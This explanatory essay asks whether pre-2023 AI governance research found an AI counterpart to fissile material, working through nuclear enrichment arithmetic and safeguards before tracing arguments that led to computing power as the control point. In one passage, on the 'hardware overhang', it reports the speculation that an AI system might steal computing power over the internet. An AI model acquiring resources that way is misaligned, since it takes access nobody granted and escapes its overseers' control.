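# The Search for an AI Equivalent of Fissile Material in Governance Research before 2023

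## What did fissile material do for nuclear control?

Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Every nuclear weapon needs kilograms of it, few plants can make it, and inspectors can weigh it. Governments have built much of nuclear arms control around this one physical input. They restrict the sale of the equipment that produces it, and nearly all of them let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keep accounts of what they hold.

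In the 2010s researchers began to study AI governance, meaning the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Some of them looked for an input to AI that could play a role similar to that of fissile material in nuclear control. If one existed, governments might be able to monitor or limit the most dangerous systems through it. Up to the end of 2022, researchers' answers differed widely. Many saw nothing in AI that a government could lock up or count. Others compared possible inputs, and computing power gradually became the leading candidate. Much of this work never mentions fissile material, and later readers have sometimes added the comparison themselves. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of what fissile material did for nuclear control, including where it fell short.

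### From ore to weapon

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits easily and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so a bomb maker has to raise the share of uranium-235. In his May 2026 explainer *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren gives around 5 per cent as the usual level for power reactors and 93 per cent as the level often cited as ideal for weapons.

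The uranium route has four stages. Miners extract the ore, and a mill turns it into uranium oxide. A conversion plant then turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. An enrichment plant feeds the gas into centrifuges, whose rotors spin at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. Each machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so operators chain hundreds or thousands together. Finally, technicians turn the enriched gas into metal, shape it and build the weapon around it. Plutonium offers a second route, in which a reactor produces the plutonium and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel, but Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal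 than enrichment.

Enrichment is the hard part of the uranium route because of the machines it requires. The electricity is cheap by comparison. On Holdren's figures, an American industrial customer would pay $100,000 to $150,000 for the power to produce 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for a crude bomb. Once the uranium is ready, the last stage is short. Holdren reports estimates that Iran would need between a month and a year to fabricate weapons from it.

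Knowledge of bomb design has also proved hard to contain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with the help of spies in the American programme, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Hands-on skill still matters, as scholars of tacit knowledge insist, but the tools that support it have spread. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, list computer simulation, precision manufacturing and automated design software among the aids now within reach of more states. They add that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that are hard for outsiders to observe, whereas enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large plants. For that reason, monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material.

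### The work in one significant quantity

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

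Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Teaching notes from MIT treat the cost of an enrichment task as directly proportional to the number of units it takes. The standard formula is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of the enriched product, the depleted leftovers (the "tails") and the feed; p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the value of the feed.

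Holdren assumes feed at 0.7 per cent uranium-235, product at 93 per cent and tails at 0.3 per cent. Since no uranium-235 is lost, each kilogram of product requires (0.93 − 0.003) / (0.007 − 0.003), or 231.75, kilograms of natural uranium, and leaves 230.75 kilograms of tails. V is 2.2246 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8855 for the feed. The work per kilogram of product is then 2.2 + 1,331.7 − 1,132.2, or about 202 SWU, which matches Holdren's result. One significant quantity at this enrichment is 25 / 0.93, or 26.9, kilograms of uranium, which takes about 5,420 SWU to produce.

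The same calculation for a plant that starts with reactor fuel at 5 per cent gives only 58 SWU per kilogram, so 71 per cent of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for an ordinary power station. Enrichment works by removing uranium-238, and most of the removal happens early. Reaching 5 per cent reduces 232 kilograms of natural uranium to 20 kilograms, and reaching 93 per cent removes only 19 more.

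The time needed to enrich uranium depends on the plant's capacity. Holdren's low estimate of Iran's total capacity before the attacks of June 2025 is 60,000 SWU a year. The table shows how many days it would take at that rate to produce one significant quantity at 93 per cent. These figures are lower bounds because they exclude any time operators would need to rearrange their centrifuges.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Work left (SWU) | Days at 60,000 SWU a year |
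|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,230 kg | 0% | 5,420 | 33 |
| Reactor fuel, 5% | 530 kg | 71% | 1,560 | 9.5 |
| Threshold of highly enriched, 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 530 | 3.2 |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 97% | 142 | 0.9 |

A large reactor takes about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, so the 530 kilograms in the second row are less than 3 per cent of one year's supply. The World Nuclear Association says governments supervise enrichment plants so tightly because of this small remaining effort.

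### How inspectors use the numbers

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they do not cover mining and ore processing. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the declaration with their own measurements and rely on seals and cameras between visits. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

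The significant quantity sets the size of the discrepancy that inspectors must be able to find. How soon they must find it depends on conversion time, the IAEA's term for how long a state would need to turn a given material into metal weapon components if everything else were ready. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for the oxide and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 per cent. The rest of the world would therefore have months of warning if a country held only reactor fuel, and weeks at best if it held highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, which by its own estimates could be too late.

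Iran shows that inspectors can account for fissile material precisely and still lose track of it quickly. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the country's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the same day, the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and it has since lost what it calls continuity of knowledge over the stocks at the affected sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed facilities by mid-November 2026, and the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the attacks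 began.

Undeclared material is a harder problem. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found that the older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. After its programme was discovered in 1991, states drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and Baker knows of no major failure where the protocol has been in force. He also notes that every programme the older system missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is a good record, though it would not include a programme that nobody has found.

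The significant quantities themselves are also disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and about eight times too high. Its analysts had earlier made the same case for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. If they are right, the worked example shrinks to some 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 680 SWU. The same method of control could still be used, but it would give far less warning.

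### If bombs had been easy

Bostrom uses a thought experiment to illustrate how much nuclear control depends on the fissile material bottleneck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by correctly arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a nuclear weapon can be made from metal, glass and batteries. Szilard would first think of secrecy, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without revealing the secret. If he convinces the American government instead, it bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Universities close departments, and some of the dismissed physicists work out what the danger is. Scientists abroad discover it independently. Once the idea spreads, the government can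 try to control the ingredients. It cannot ban metal, which civilisation depends on, but it could conceivably ban glass and batteries. The authorities stop production and confiscate what they can find, but some people hide their stocks and a few destroy cities. Enforcement eventually involves paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, public order collapses. He concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

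The IAEA can concentrate on some 1,300 places. In Bostrom's hypothetical world, the police have to watch everybody, because every house contains the ingredients and the recipe fits in a sentence. He chose an extreme case deliberately, and few technologies make so much destruction so easy. For biology, he suggests an intermediate arrangement in which a small number of closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. This would create by policy a bottleneck that does not exist naturally.

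### Eight tests for an AI counterpart

Each feature of fissile material in this account contributes to nuclear control, so an AI input meant to serve the same purpose would need most of them. Uranium itself does not fully have all of these features.

1. Necessary. Anyone who wants the dangerous capability must have the input. No nuclear weapon works without fissile material.
2. Hard to substitute. Uranium-235, plutonium and uranium-233 are the materials that matter. The IAEA's governing board also considered neptunium and americium in 1999, judged the risk much lower and settled for lighter monitoring. The list of alternatives is short.
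3. Hard to produce. Otherwise a buyer whom suppliers turn away simply makes the input at home.
4. Excludable. Suppliers must be able to keep the input from particular people or states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, keeps a list of materials and equipment that its members sell only under safeguards. Iran was once a part-owner of Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, and never had access to the technology.
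5. Detectable. Outsiders must be able to notice production or use. Here uranium has become worse over time: a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, against 2,500 for the older gaseous diffusion process, and about 110 good commercial centrifuges could produce one significant quantity in a year.
6. Countable. A unit must exist that relates the amount of the input to the danger, as the significant quantity does, even if experts quarrel over its size.
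7. Made by few. Four companies accounted for nearly all of the 61.5 million SWU of annual capacity that the World Nuclear Association lists for 2022.
8. Separable from harmless use. Ordinary power reactors have no need of uranium above about 5 per cent, which lets governments treat high enrichment as a warning sign. Yet the fuel itself embodies 71 per cent of the work for a bomb, and states may lawfully take nuclear material out of safeguards for uses such as submarine propulsion.

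Some of these tests matter more than others. An input that is unnecessary or easy to replace is useless for control, even if it is easy to count. An input that fails only the separability test can still be used for control, but the controls will burden everyone who uses it for innocent purposes. Countability matters most when rivals have signed an agreement and want proof of each other's compliance, and less when a country only wants to deny an input to an adversary.

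Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, later named four properties that make computing power attractive to policymakers: people can detect it, quantify it and keep others from using it, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. These closely match four of the tests. Researchers before 2023 mostly had no such checklist and argued over the same features in looser terms.

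### What goes into an AI system

Sastry and colleagues describe three technical inputs to AI, data, algorithms and compute, along with the talent needed to use them. Data are the examples from which a system learns, such as text and images from the internet. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that determine how the system is built and how it learns. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. Most of it now comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for machine learning calculations, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. The compute used in a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Talent is the skill of the researchers and engineers who choose the data, invent the algorithms and keep thousands of chips working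 together.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer passes examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a huge number of times. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of data and how often the developers reuse the data. Training the largest models uses thousands of chips in a data centre and produces a file containing the weights.

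Running a trained model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, a user supplies a question or an image, and the chips calculate a response. A single response takes far less compute than training, but there are so many users that inference already consumed most AI compute in 2024, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

A government that wanted to control AI through its inputs could intervene before training, while developers gather chips, data and staff, or later, when someone needs hardware to run the trained model. Model weights complicate both approaches because they can be copied as easily as any other file. Each additional uranium bomb requires about 25 kilograms more fissile material, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it again.

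## Why did early writers on advanced AI see no such input?

Most people who wrote about controlling advanced AI between 2000 and 2014 expected it to depend on ideas anyone could copy and computers anyone could buy. Several knew the nuclear comparison well and used it to explain why AI would be harder to control. This writing was usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at nearly every mental task.

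### Knowledge in place of raw materials

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer designer Bill Joy (2000) compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials so rare that they were effectively unavailable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Unlike uranium, knowledge does not have to be mined and refined, and people can copy it freely and cannot take it back once it is out. He also expected less warning, because the breakthrough to self-replicating robots might come suddenly, whereas the Manhattan Project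 had ended with a large and difficult last step.

This argument fits AI less well than Joy suggests, because he thought intelligent robots would need computers about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought industry could probably build such machines in quantity by 2030. He had helped design three families of microprocessors, and he wrote uneasily that his work might supply the tools for replacing humanity. So he saw that AI had a physical precondition, but he did not treat it as something to control. He instead proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

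Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AGI, examined the nuclear comparison more closely. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better successors at increasing speed. Opponents of regulation argued that competition between countries would defeat it, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asked how regulating AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

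Shulman returned to the question with Stuart Armstrong in an extended abstract of 2011. They thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident during development could threaten everyone and the first country to succeed might be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. But they thought an agreement on AI would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials, large specialised equipment and other inputs that are easy to identify, while AI research needs "only skilled researchers and computing hardware".

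Later researchers examined talent and compute as possible control points, but Shulman and Armstrong mention them to show how little an AI project needs. In their short abstract, they do not discuss whether either input is scarce or who makes the hardware.

### What inspectors would have to watch

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout the territory of every participating state. This is close to Bostrom's imagined world where bombs are easy to make and the police have to watch everybody. Inspectors would also have less room for delay. Other countries can punish a state after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore them. Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible solution in early AI systems, which might help to enforce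 an agreement.

Joy held that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to how hard it is to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones. Nuclear technology had divided reasonably well into civilian and military uses, and instruments could easily detect radioactivity. Companies were developing the newer technologies for sale, so inspectors would have to look inside commercial laboratories and computer networks, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. Joy called the problem difficult but "not an unsolvable one". He hoped that scientists would swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

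In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis considered the idea futile. A nuclear bomb involves relatively few technologies and substantial infrastructure, but he argued that there were many routes to human-level AI and that researchers would probably discover more. Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the work. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote, and he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

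McGinnis also pointed out that scientists who took Joy's oath would struggle to keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually lead to dangerous AI. This seems a better objection than the one about garage research, since it would hold even if the research were expensive. Regulators know which isotopes make a bomb, but they have no comparable list of the ideas that lead to dangerous AI.

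His standard was very demanding, however. He thought international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, and he cited Iran and North Korea as evidence that it is hard to make states disarm. Someone who doubts that a nuclear ban can be verified will probably reject any AI counterpart to uranium, however close the resemblance. Baker's later review of nuclear verification is more favourable.

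In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed earlier proposals. Most of the regulatory ones concerned research. Yampolskiy had suggested university review boards that could supervise AGI projects, limit their funding or ban them. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk. Another proposal was a treaty obliging states to regulate a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". All of these require someone to decide what counts as AGI research, but they cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary AI, which would leave a monitor without a threshold comparable to the significant quantity for fissile material.

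Sotala and Yampolskiy were less certain than McGinnis that a project could stay hidden. They noted that advanced research tends to need major investment and that even fairly modest surveillance might detect it. Elsewhere in the survey, they repeat the usual view that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and is much harder to detect. These remarks are hard to reconcile without knowing what an AGI project would cost, and nobody knew. The remark about investment has held up better. Data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and an agreement could compel their operators to produce records of use.

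Bostrom faced the same uncertainty in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected governments to want control of any project on their territory that they thought was close to success, but he thought their chance of finding such a project depended partly on its size. Copying a human brain in software would take a lot of equipment and many kinds of expertise. AI written from scratch might take a very large research programme or only a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker.

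Some writers expected surveillance to improve. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought private developers would find it harder to stay hidden as governments got better at watching them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Shulman suggested AI could help analyse the results of mass surveillance, or serve as an inspector with full access to a state's secrets that could report only treaty violations. Even so, Tomasik suspected that robotic and nanotechnology weapons might be a better guide to an AI arms race than nuclear weapons, because states could build them more secretly.

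A government also has to want to restrict the technology. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the risks with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, because trying would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. McGinnis made a similar argument about hardware. Growing computer power is central to military technology, so he thought no state would give it up on its own, and an American withdrawal would only encourage rogue nations.

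### Cheap computers

These writers thought hardware mattered. McGinnis gave three conditions for human-level AI: hardware must be adequate, thinking must not depend on the material that carries it out, and programmers must be able to write the software. He expected computers to match the hardware capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030, and found it hard to believe that they would not do so by mid-century.

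The forecast rested on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, it falls by a factor of about 32 in ten years and 1,000 in twenty. A machine that only a government can afford today may be affordable for a university department in twenty years. A control system could not rely for long on an input whose price fell that quickly if the amount needed stayed the same.

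By the early 2010s the threshold already seemed close. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite two estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10^14 operations a second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Bostrom. In November 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer could perform about 10^16 floating-point operations a second, and the five-hundredth fastest about 10^13. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that floating-point operations are not strictly comparable with the operations in the brain estimates, but by Moravec's figure some existing machines had more than enough power.

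The survey therefore discusses a "hardware overhang". If software lags behind hardware, computing power may be so cheap and plentiful by the time someone invents AGI that thousands or millions of copies can run at once. Amazon and Google were already renting out large amounts of computing power by the hour. An AI system might also steal computing power over the internet, which is not possible with enriched uranium. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, infected at least 75,000 computers in half an hour. On this view, the hardware will already be everywhere when the danger arrives, so controls on new chips will come too late.

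### Two proposals to restrict hardware

Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed restricting hardware in one short paragraph. They placed it among proposals to relinquish technology, which they did not consider viable because no society had permanently given up such a general-purpose technology. One of the two hardware proposals came from Anthony Berglas, who wanted to stop AGI research, outlaw the production of more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy he no longer thought this would work.

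The other came from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who first published *Slowing Moore's Law* in 2012 and has revised it since. Branwen argued that chip manufacturing was highly centralised. Fewer than 14 companies did most of it, and fewer manufacturers could make each new generation of chips. About 20 could make them at the 130-nanometre level, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. A fab, or chip factory, cost around $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. Branwen thought such plants would be hard for terrorists to attack but easy for governments to regulate or shut.

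Branwen argued that regulation would achieve its purpose of slowing progress even if chipmakers responded by building smaller plants in more places, because small-scale manufacturing is so inefficient that prices would rise. He acknowledged serious drawbacks, including slower economic growth and more expensive electronics for poor countries, and he did not claim to have shown that anyone should impose such regulation.

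He also asked only whether governments could delay whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain in software. Estimates of the computing power this would take ranged from 10^18 to 10^43 floating-point operations a second. AI written from scratch might take a similar amount, or far less if programmers found efficient algorithms, so slower hardware would make AI more likely to arrive before emulation. He paid more attention to chip factories than any other writer in these years, but he still thought that good enough algorithms might make them unnecessary for AI.

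Branwen defended a stronger version in a 2014 forum discussion about nuclear history and AI. One participant had argued that AGI needs no obscure materials that a government could control, that anyone can copy software, and that AGI might run on ordinary machines without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Branwen answered that AGI would need enormous computing power, and therefore chip factories that each cost more than the Manhattan Project. This was an overstatement, since his own essay puts the wartime project at $25 to $30 billion in 2012 money, and most chip factories of that period cost less than half as much. Only a planned Taiwanese plant, projected at more than $26 billion, came near it. Still, he had shifted the search for a scarce material from the software to the factories that made its hardware. He was less sure whether the first AGI would need a vast project at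 all ("Maybe, maybe not"). If it did not, he added, an AGI arms race could be much faster and more volatile than the nuclear one.

### The argument in three premises

No author in this period set out the whole argument formally, but most of them relied on some version of it:

1. **Insight.** The decisive ingredient of advanced AI is an idea about how to build it.
2. **Ordinary hardware.** Anyone with the idea can carry it out on computers that are widely available, or soon will be.
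3. **Free copying.** Once the program exists, duplicating it costs almost nothing.

If all three are true, governments have no physical input to withhold or count, which leaves them with the surveillance of people and computers that Shulman and Armstrong described.

The argument depends mostly on the hardware premise. If that premise is false and advanced AI needs machines that few people can obtain, the idea may still leak and the program may still spread, but most people who get either one will lack the machine needed to use it. Governments would then have a physical input to control, even though insight matters and software can be copied freely.

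The early writers had reasons for seeing no such input. Much AI research around 2010 took place in university departments on modest budgets, and McGinnis limited part of his claim to "current levels of technology". But the writers based their estimates of future needs mostly on the brain, which they measured in operations per second. This is the speed needed to run a mind, and it leaves out the total computation needed to produce one by training.

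At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second, a brain performs roughly 10^23 operations in its first 30 years. A computer of the same speed would also take 30 years. To finish in 90 days, it would have to be about 120 times as fast, at 1.2 × 10^16 operations a second, roughly the capacity of the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2012. Nobody knew whether a machine would need as much experience as a person, or much more. Still, even if running a mind took fairly little computing power, training one could require the most powerful computers available. The growth in compute that later undercut the hardware premise was in training.

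The insight premise also depended on an older picture of AI. Many of these authors imagined a fairly compact program, sometimes called a seed AI, that would improve itself once its designers got a few principles right. Bostrom thought that a small team or even one person might build such a program if the design was simple, but that a system with many parts to tune would take a larger project. Modern neural networks acquire most of their abilities in training. Their designers still need good ideas, but a rival who learns how a model works still has to repeat the training or steal the weights.

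Trained weights are as easy to copy as the hand-written programs these writers had in mind.

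## Why did arms control scholars call AI too diffuse?

On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference, AI and robotics researchers announced an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosts the text as *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them cheaply. They expected the weapons to eventually reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.

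The signatories' example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. They left out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose the targets for those weapons. The line about raw materials is therefore about a finished weapon made of a small airframe, a camera, an explosive and software light enough to run on board. The signatories did not discuss what it takes to train that software or the most capable general models, so their claim does not extend to AI in general.

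They still thought control was possible. Because the weapons would be cheap, they thought it was urgent to act before an arms race began, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. As precedents they cited the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported. Their proposal therefore relied on law and on researchers' reluctance to build such weapons.

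### Too late for a ban

Edward Moore Geist (2016) replied a year later in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*. He argued that AI research had been tied to defence for so long that the race the signatories hoped to prevent was already well under way.

He also thought the campaign's focus was too narrow, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and engage targets. For example, software might find an enemy's hidden missile launchers and report their positions to a human commander. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover this software because it fires nothing, yet it could make a nuclear-armed state fear for its deterrent. Inspectors also could not detect it by examining the country's drones and missiles.

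Geist wanted AI researchers to develop a security culture, monitor new weapons technology and prepare for "Track II" diplomacy, meaning informal talks between people who do not officially represent their governments. He hoped these habits would become the foundation of later arms control agreements. His proposals relied on organising researchers rather than guarding a material, which AI lacks.

Other scholars disputed the phrase "arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries are competing to develop and adopt military AI but argues that this competition does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. The distinction matters in practice because an agreement can cap nuclear arsenals, which each side can try to count, but there is no obvious total to cap when countries compete to put better software into logistics, intelligence and weapons.

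### Nuclear weapons as one precedent among four

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology by cost, complexity, dual use and ease of monitoring. The range of cases was useful for thinking about AI, because nuclear weapons are an unusually favourable case for arms control.

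A nuclear programme is expensive and technically demanding, and outsiders can look for its enrichment plants and reactors. Military aerospace is also expensive, but it shares engineers and factories with civil aviation. A small group can write a damaging computer program on ordinary machines, and a biological laboratory may do the same work for a vaccine as for a weapon. Governments have had to manage all four technologies, but only nuclear technology depended on a rare material they could control.

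AI systems fall at different points on these scales. Image recognition for a small drone may be cheap and hard to monitor, while developing a much more capable system may cost more than most countries can afford. A single score for "AI" would average the two and describe neither accurately.

According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 scholarly works, Allen and Chan used the precedents to think about American policy as a whole. They stressed preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful use and reducing the risk of catastrophe. They also found that governments repeatedly had to manage commercial interests. These aims can conflict, because a government that wants its own companies to lead in a technology has a reason to help it spread through the economy, which makes later restrictions harder.

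### An engine rather than a missile

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the fullest account of how military AI might spread. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) focuses on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one limited task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Horowitz set artificial general intelligence aside, though he doubted that any country would get so far ahead in it that others could not catch up.

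Horowitz compared AI to the internal combustion engine and electricity, general-purpose technologies useful in many products, and called AI "the ultimate enabler". Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military's use of AI, similarly argued in Defense One (2018) that AI is not a weapon and that the term covers a range of techniques with varied uses. This breadth complicates arms control. A government that wants to limit tanks can count them, but it would learn little from counting engines, since most engines are in cars and tractors.

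To assess how fast such a technology would spread between armed forces, Horowitz drew on his adoption capacity theory, which explains the spread of a military innovation by its financial and organisational demands. Adoption is slower when the hardware is expensive, or when the innovation requires an army to reorganise or threatens the status of its leading officers. Commercial demand speeds it up. For example, merchants who wanted to ship goods quickly helped to build the dense railway networks that armies later used, so no country could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth technology, by contrast, has only military uses and is costly and complex, and few countries have managed to copy it.

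Horowitz then described two possible futures. In the first, the important military uses of AI are closely related to commercial products. Google had released its machine learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and many researchers published their findings openly. Companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might lead or follow closely. Horowitz thought this would resemble the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century more than the space race between two governments.

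In the second future, the important uses of AI are specific to war. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no close commercial equivalent, and even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection against jamming, hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Horowitz called such technologies "excludable" because a rival would have to steal them or work out how to copy them from what it could observe.

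Even in Horowitz's second scenario, where AI is less diffuse, the barrier to rivals is weaker than the one fissile material provides. A rival lacks only knowledge and experience, both of which it may acquire, and there is no physical ingredient that suppliers could withhold.

He came closer to one when he discussed hardware. He wrote that developers need more computing hardware to train more complex algorithms. Others can then use the trained algorithm without that hardware, and running it takes far less power. If the cost of computing kept falling, AI would spread first to countries that already had advanced technology companies. If the hardware for complex algorithms remained too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only deliberately, through trade or agreements between states, or through espionage.

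In that passage, Horowitz was asking which countries would gain power. He did not propose restricting hardware, although in hindsight the passage can look like an early case for controlling compute. He also left open whether costs would rise or fall.

### What "diffuse" meant

Horowitz used "diffuse" as a verb for a technology spreading from one country to another, and Hatz later used it as an adjective for the whole ecosystem in which people develop AI. People in the debate used the word to make at least four claims: that AI has many developers, that it comes from civilian industry, that outsiders cannot see it, and that copies cost almost nothing. Each claim is relevant to different items among the eight tests for an AI counterpart to fissile material.

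| Claim | Tests it bears on | The same issue with uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | 3 (hard to produce), 7 (made by few) | Safeguards apply in 190 states, but four companies have nearly all the listed enrichment capacity |
| Civilian origin | 4 (excludable), 8 (separable from harmless use) | Reactor fuel already embodies 71% of the work for a bomb |
| Invisible software | 5 (detectable), 6 (countable) | A small laboratory can assemble a weapon unseen, but enrichment is easier to detect |
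| Cheap replication | 1 (necessary), 6 (countable) | Each further bomb needs about 25 kg more uranium-235 |

The answers also depend on whether "AI" refers to applications or to frontier development. An application is a particular use, such as a targeting system or a program that sorts drone footage. Frontier development is the training of the most capable models of the day. The security scholars wrote mostly about applications, and much of what they said does not apply to frontier development.

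Horowitz had good evidence that more than two countries were pursuing military AI. South Korea had developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous weapon for guarding the demilitarised zone. Israel was funding software to predict rocket launches and analyse video. Singapore was investing heavily, and countries with small populations, such as Australia, had a reason to replace soldiers with machines.

But the test is how many producers the input has. Many countries run nuclear power stations on fuel they cannot enrich themselves. Similarly, thirty armed forces could build AI applications while all buying an essential input from the same few suppliers. A large number of users would rule out control through an input only if most of them could also make it, and neither Horowitz's examples nor the open letter settles whether they could. The claim that AI was too diffuse was sound for applications but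 unproven for frontier development, where Horowitz himself thought the price of computing power might exclude all but the wealthiest companies and countries.

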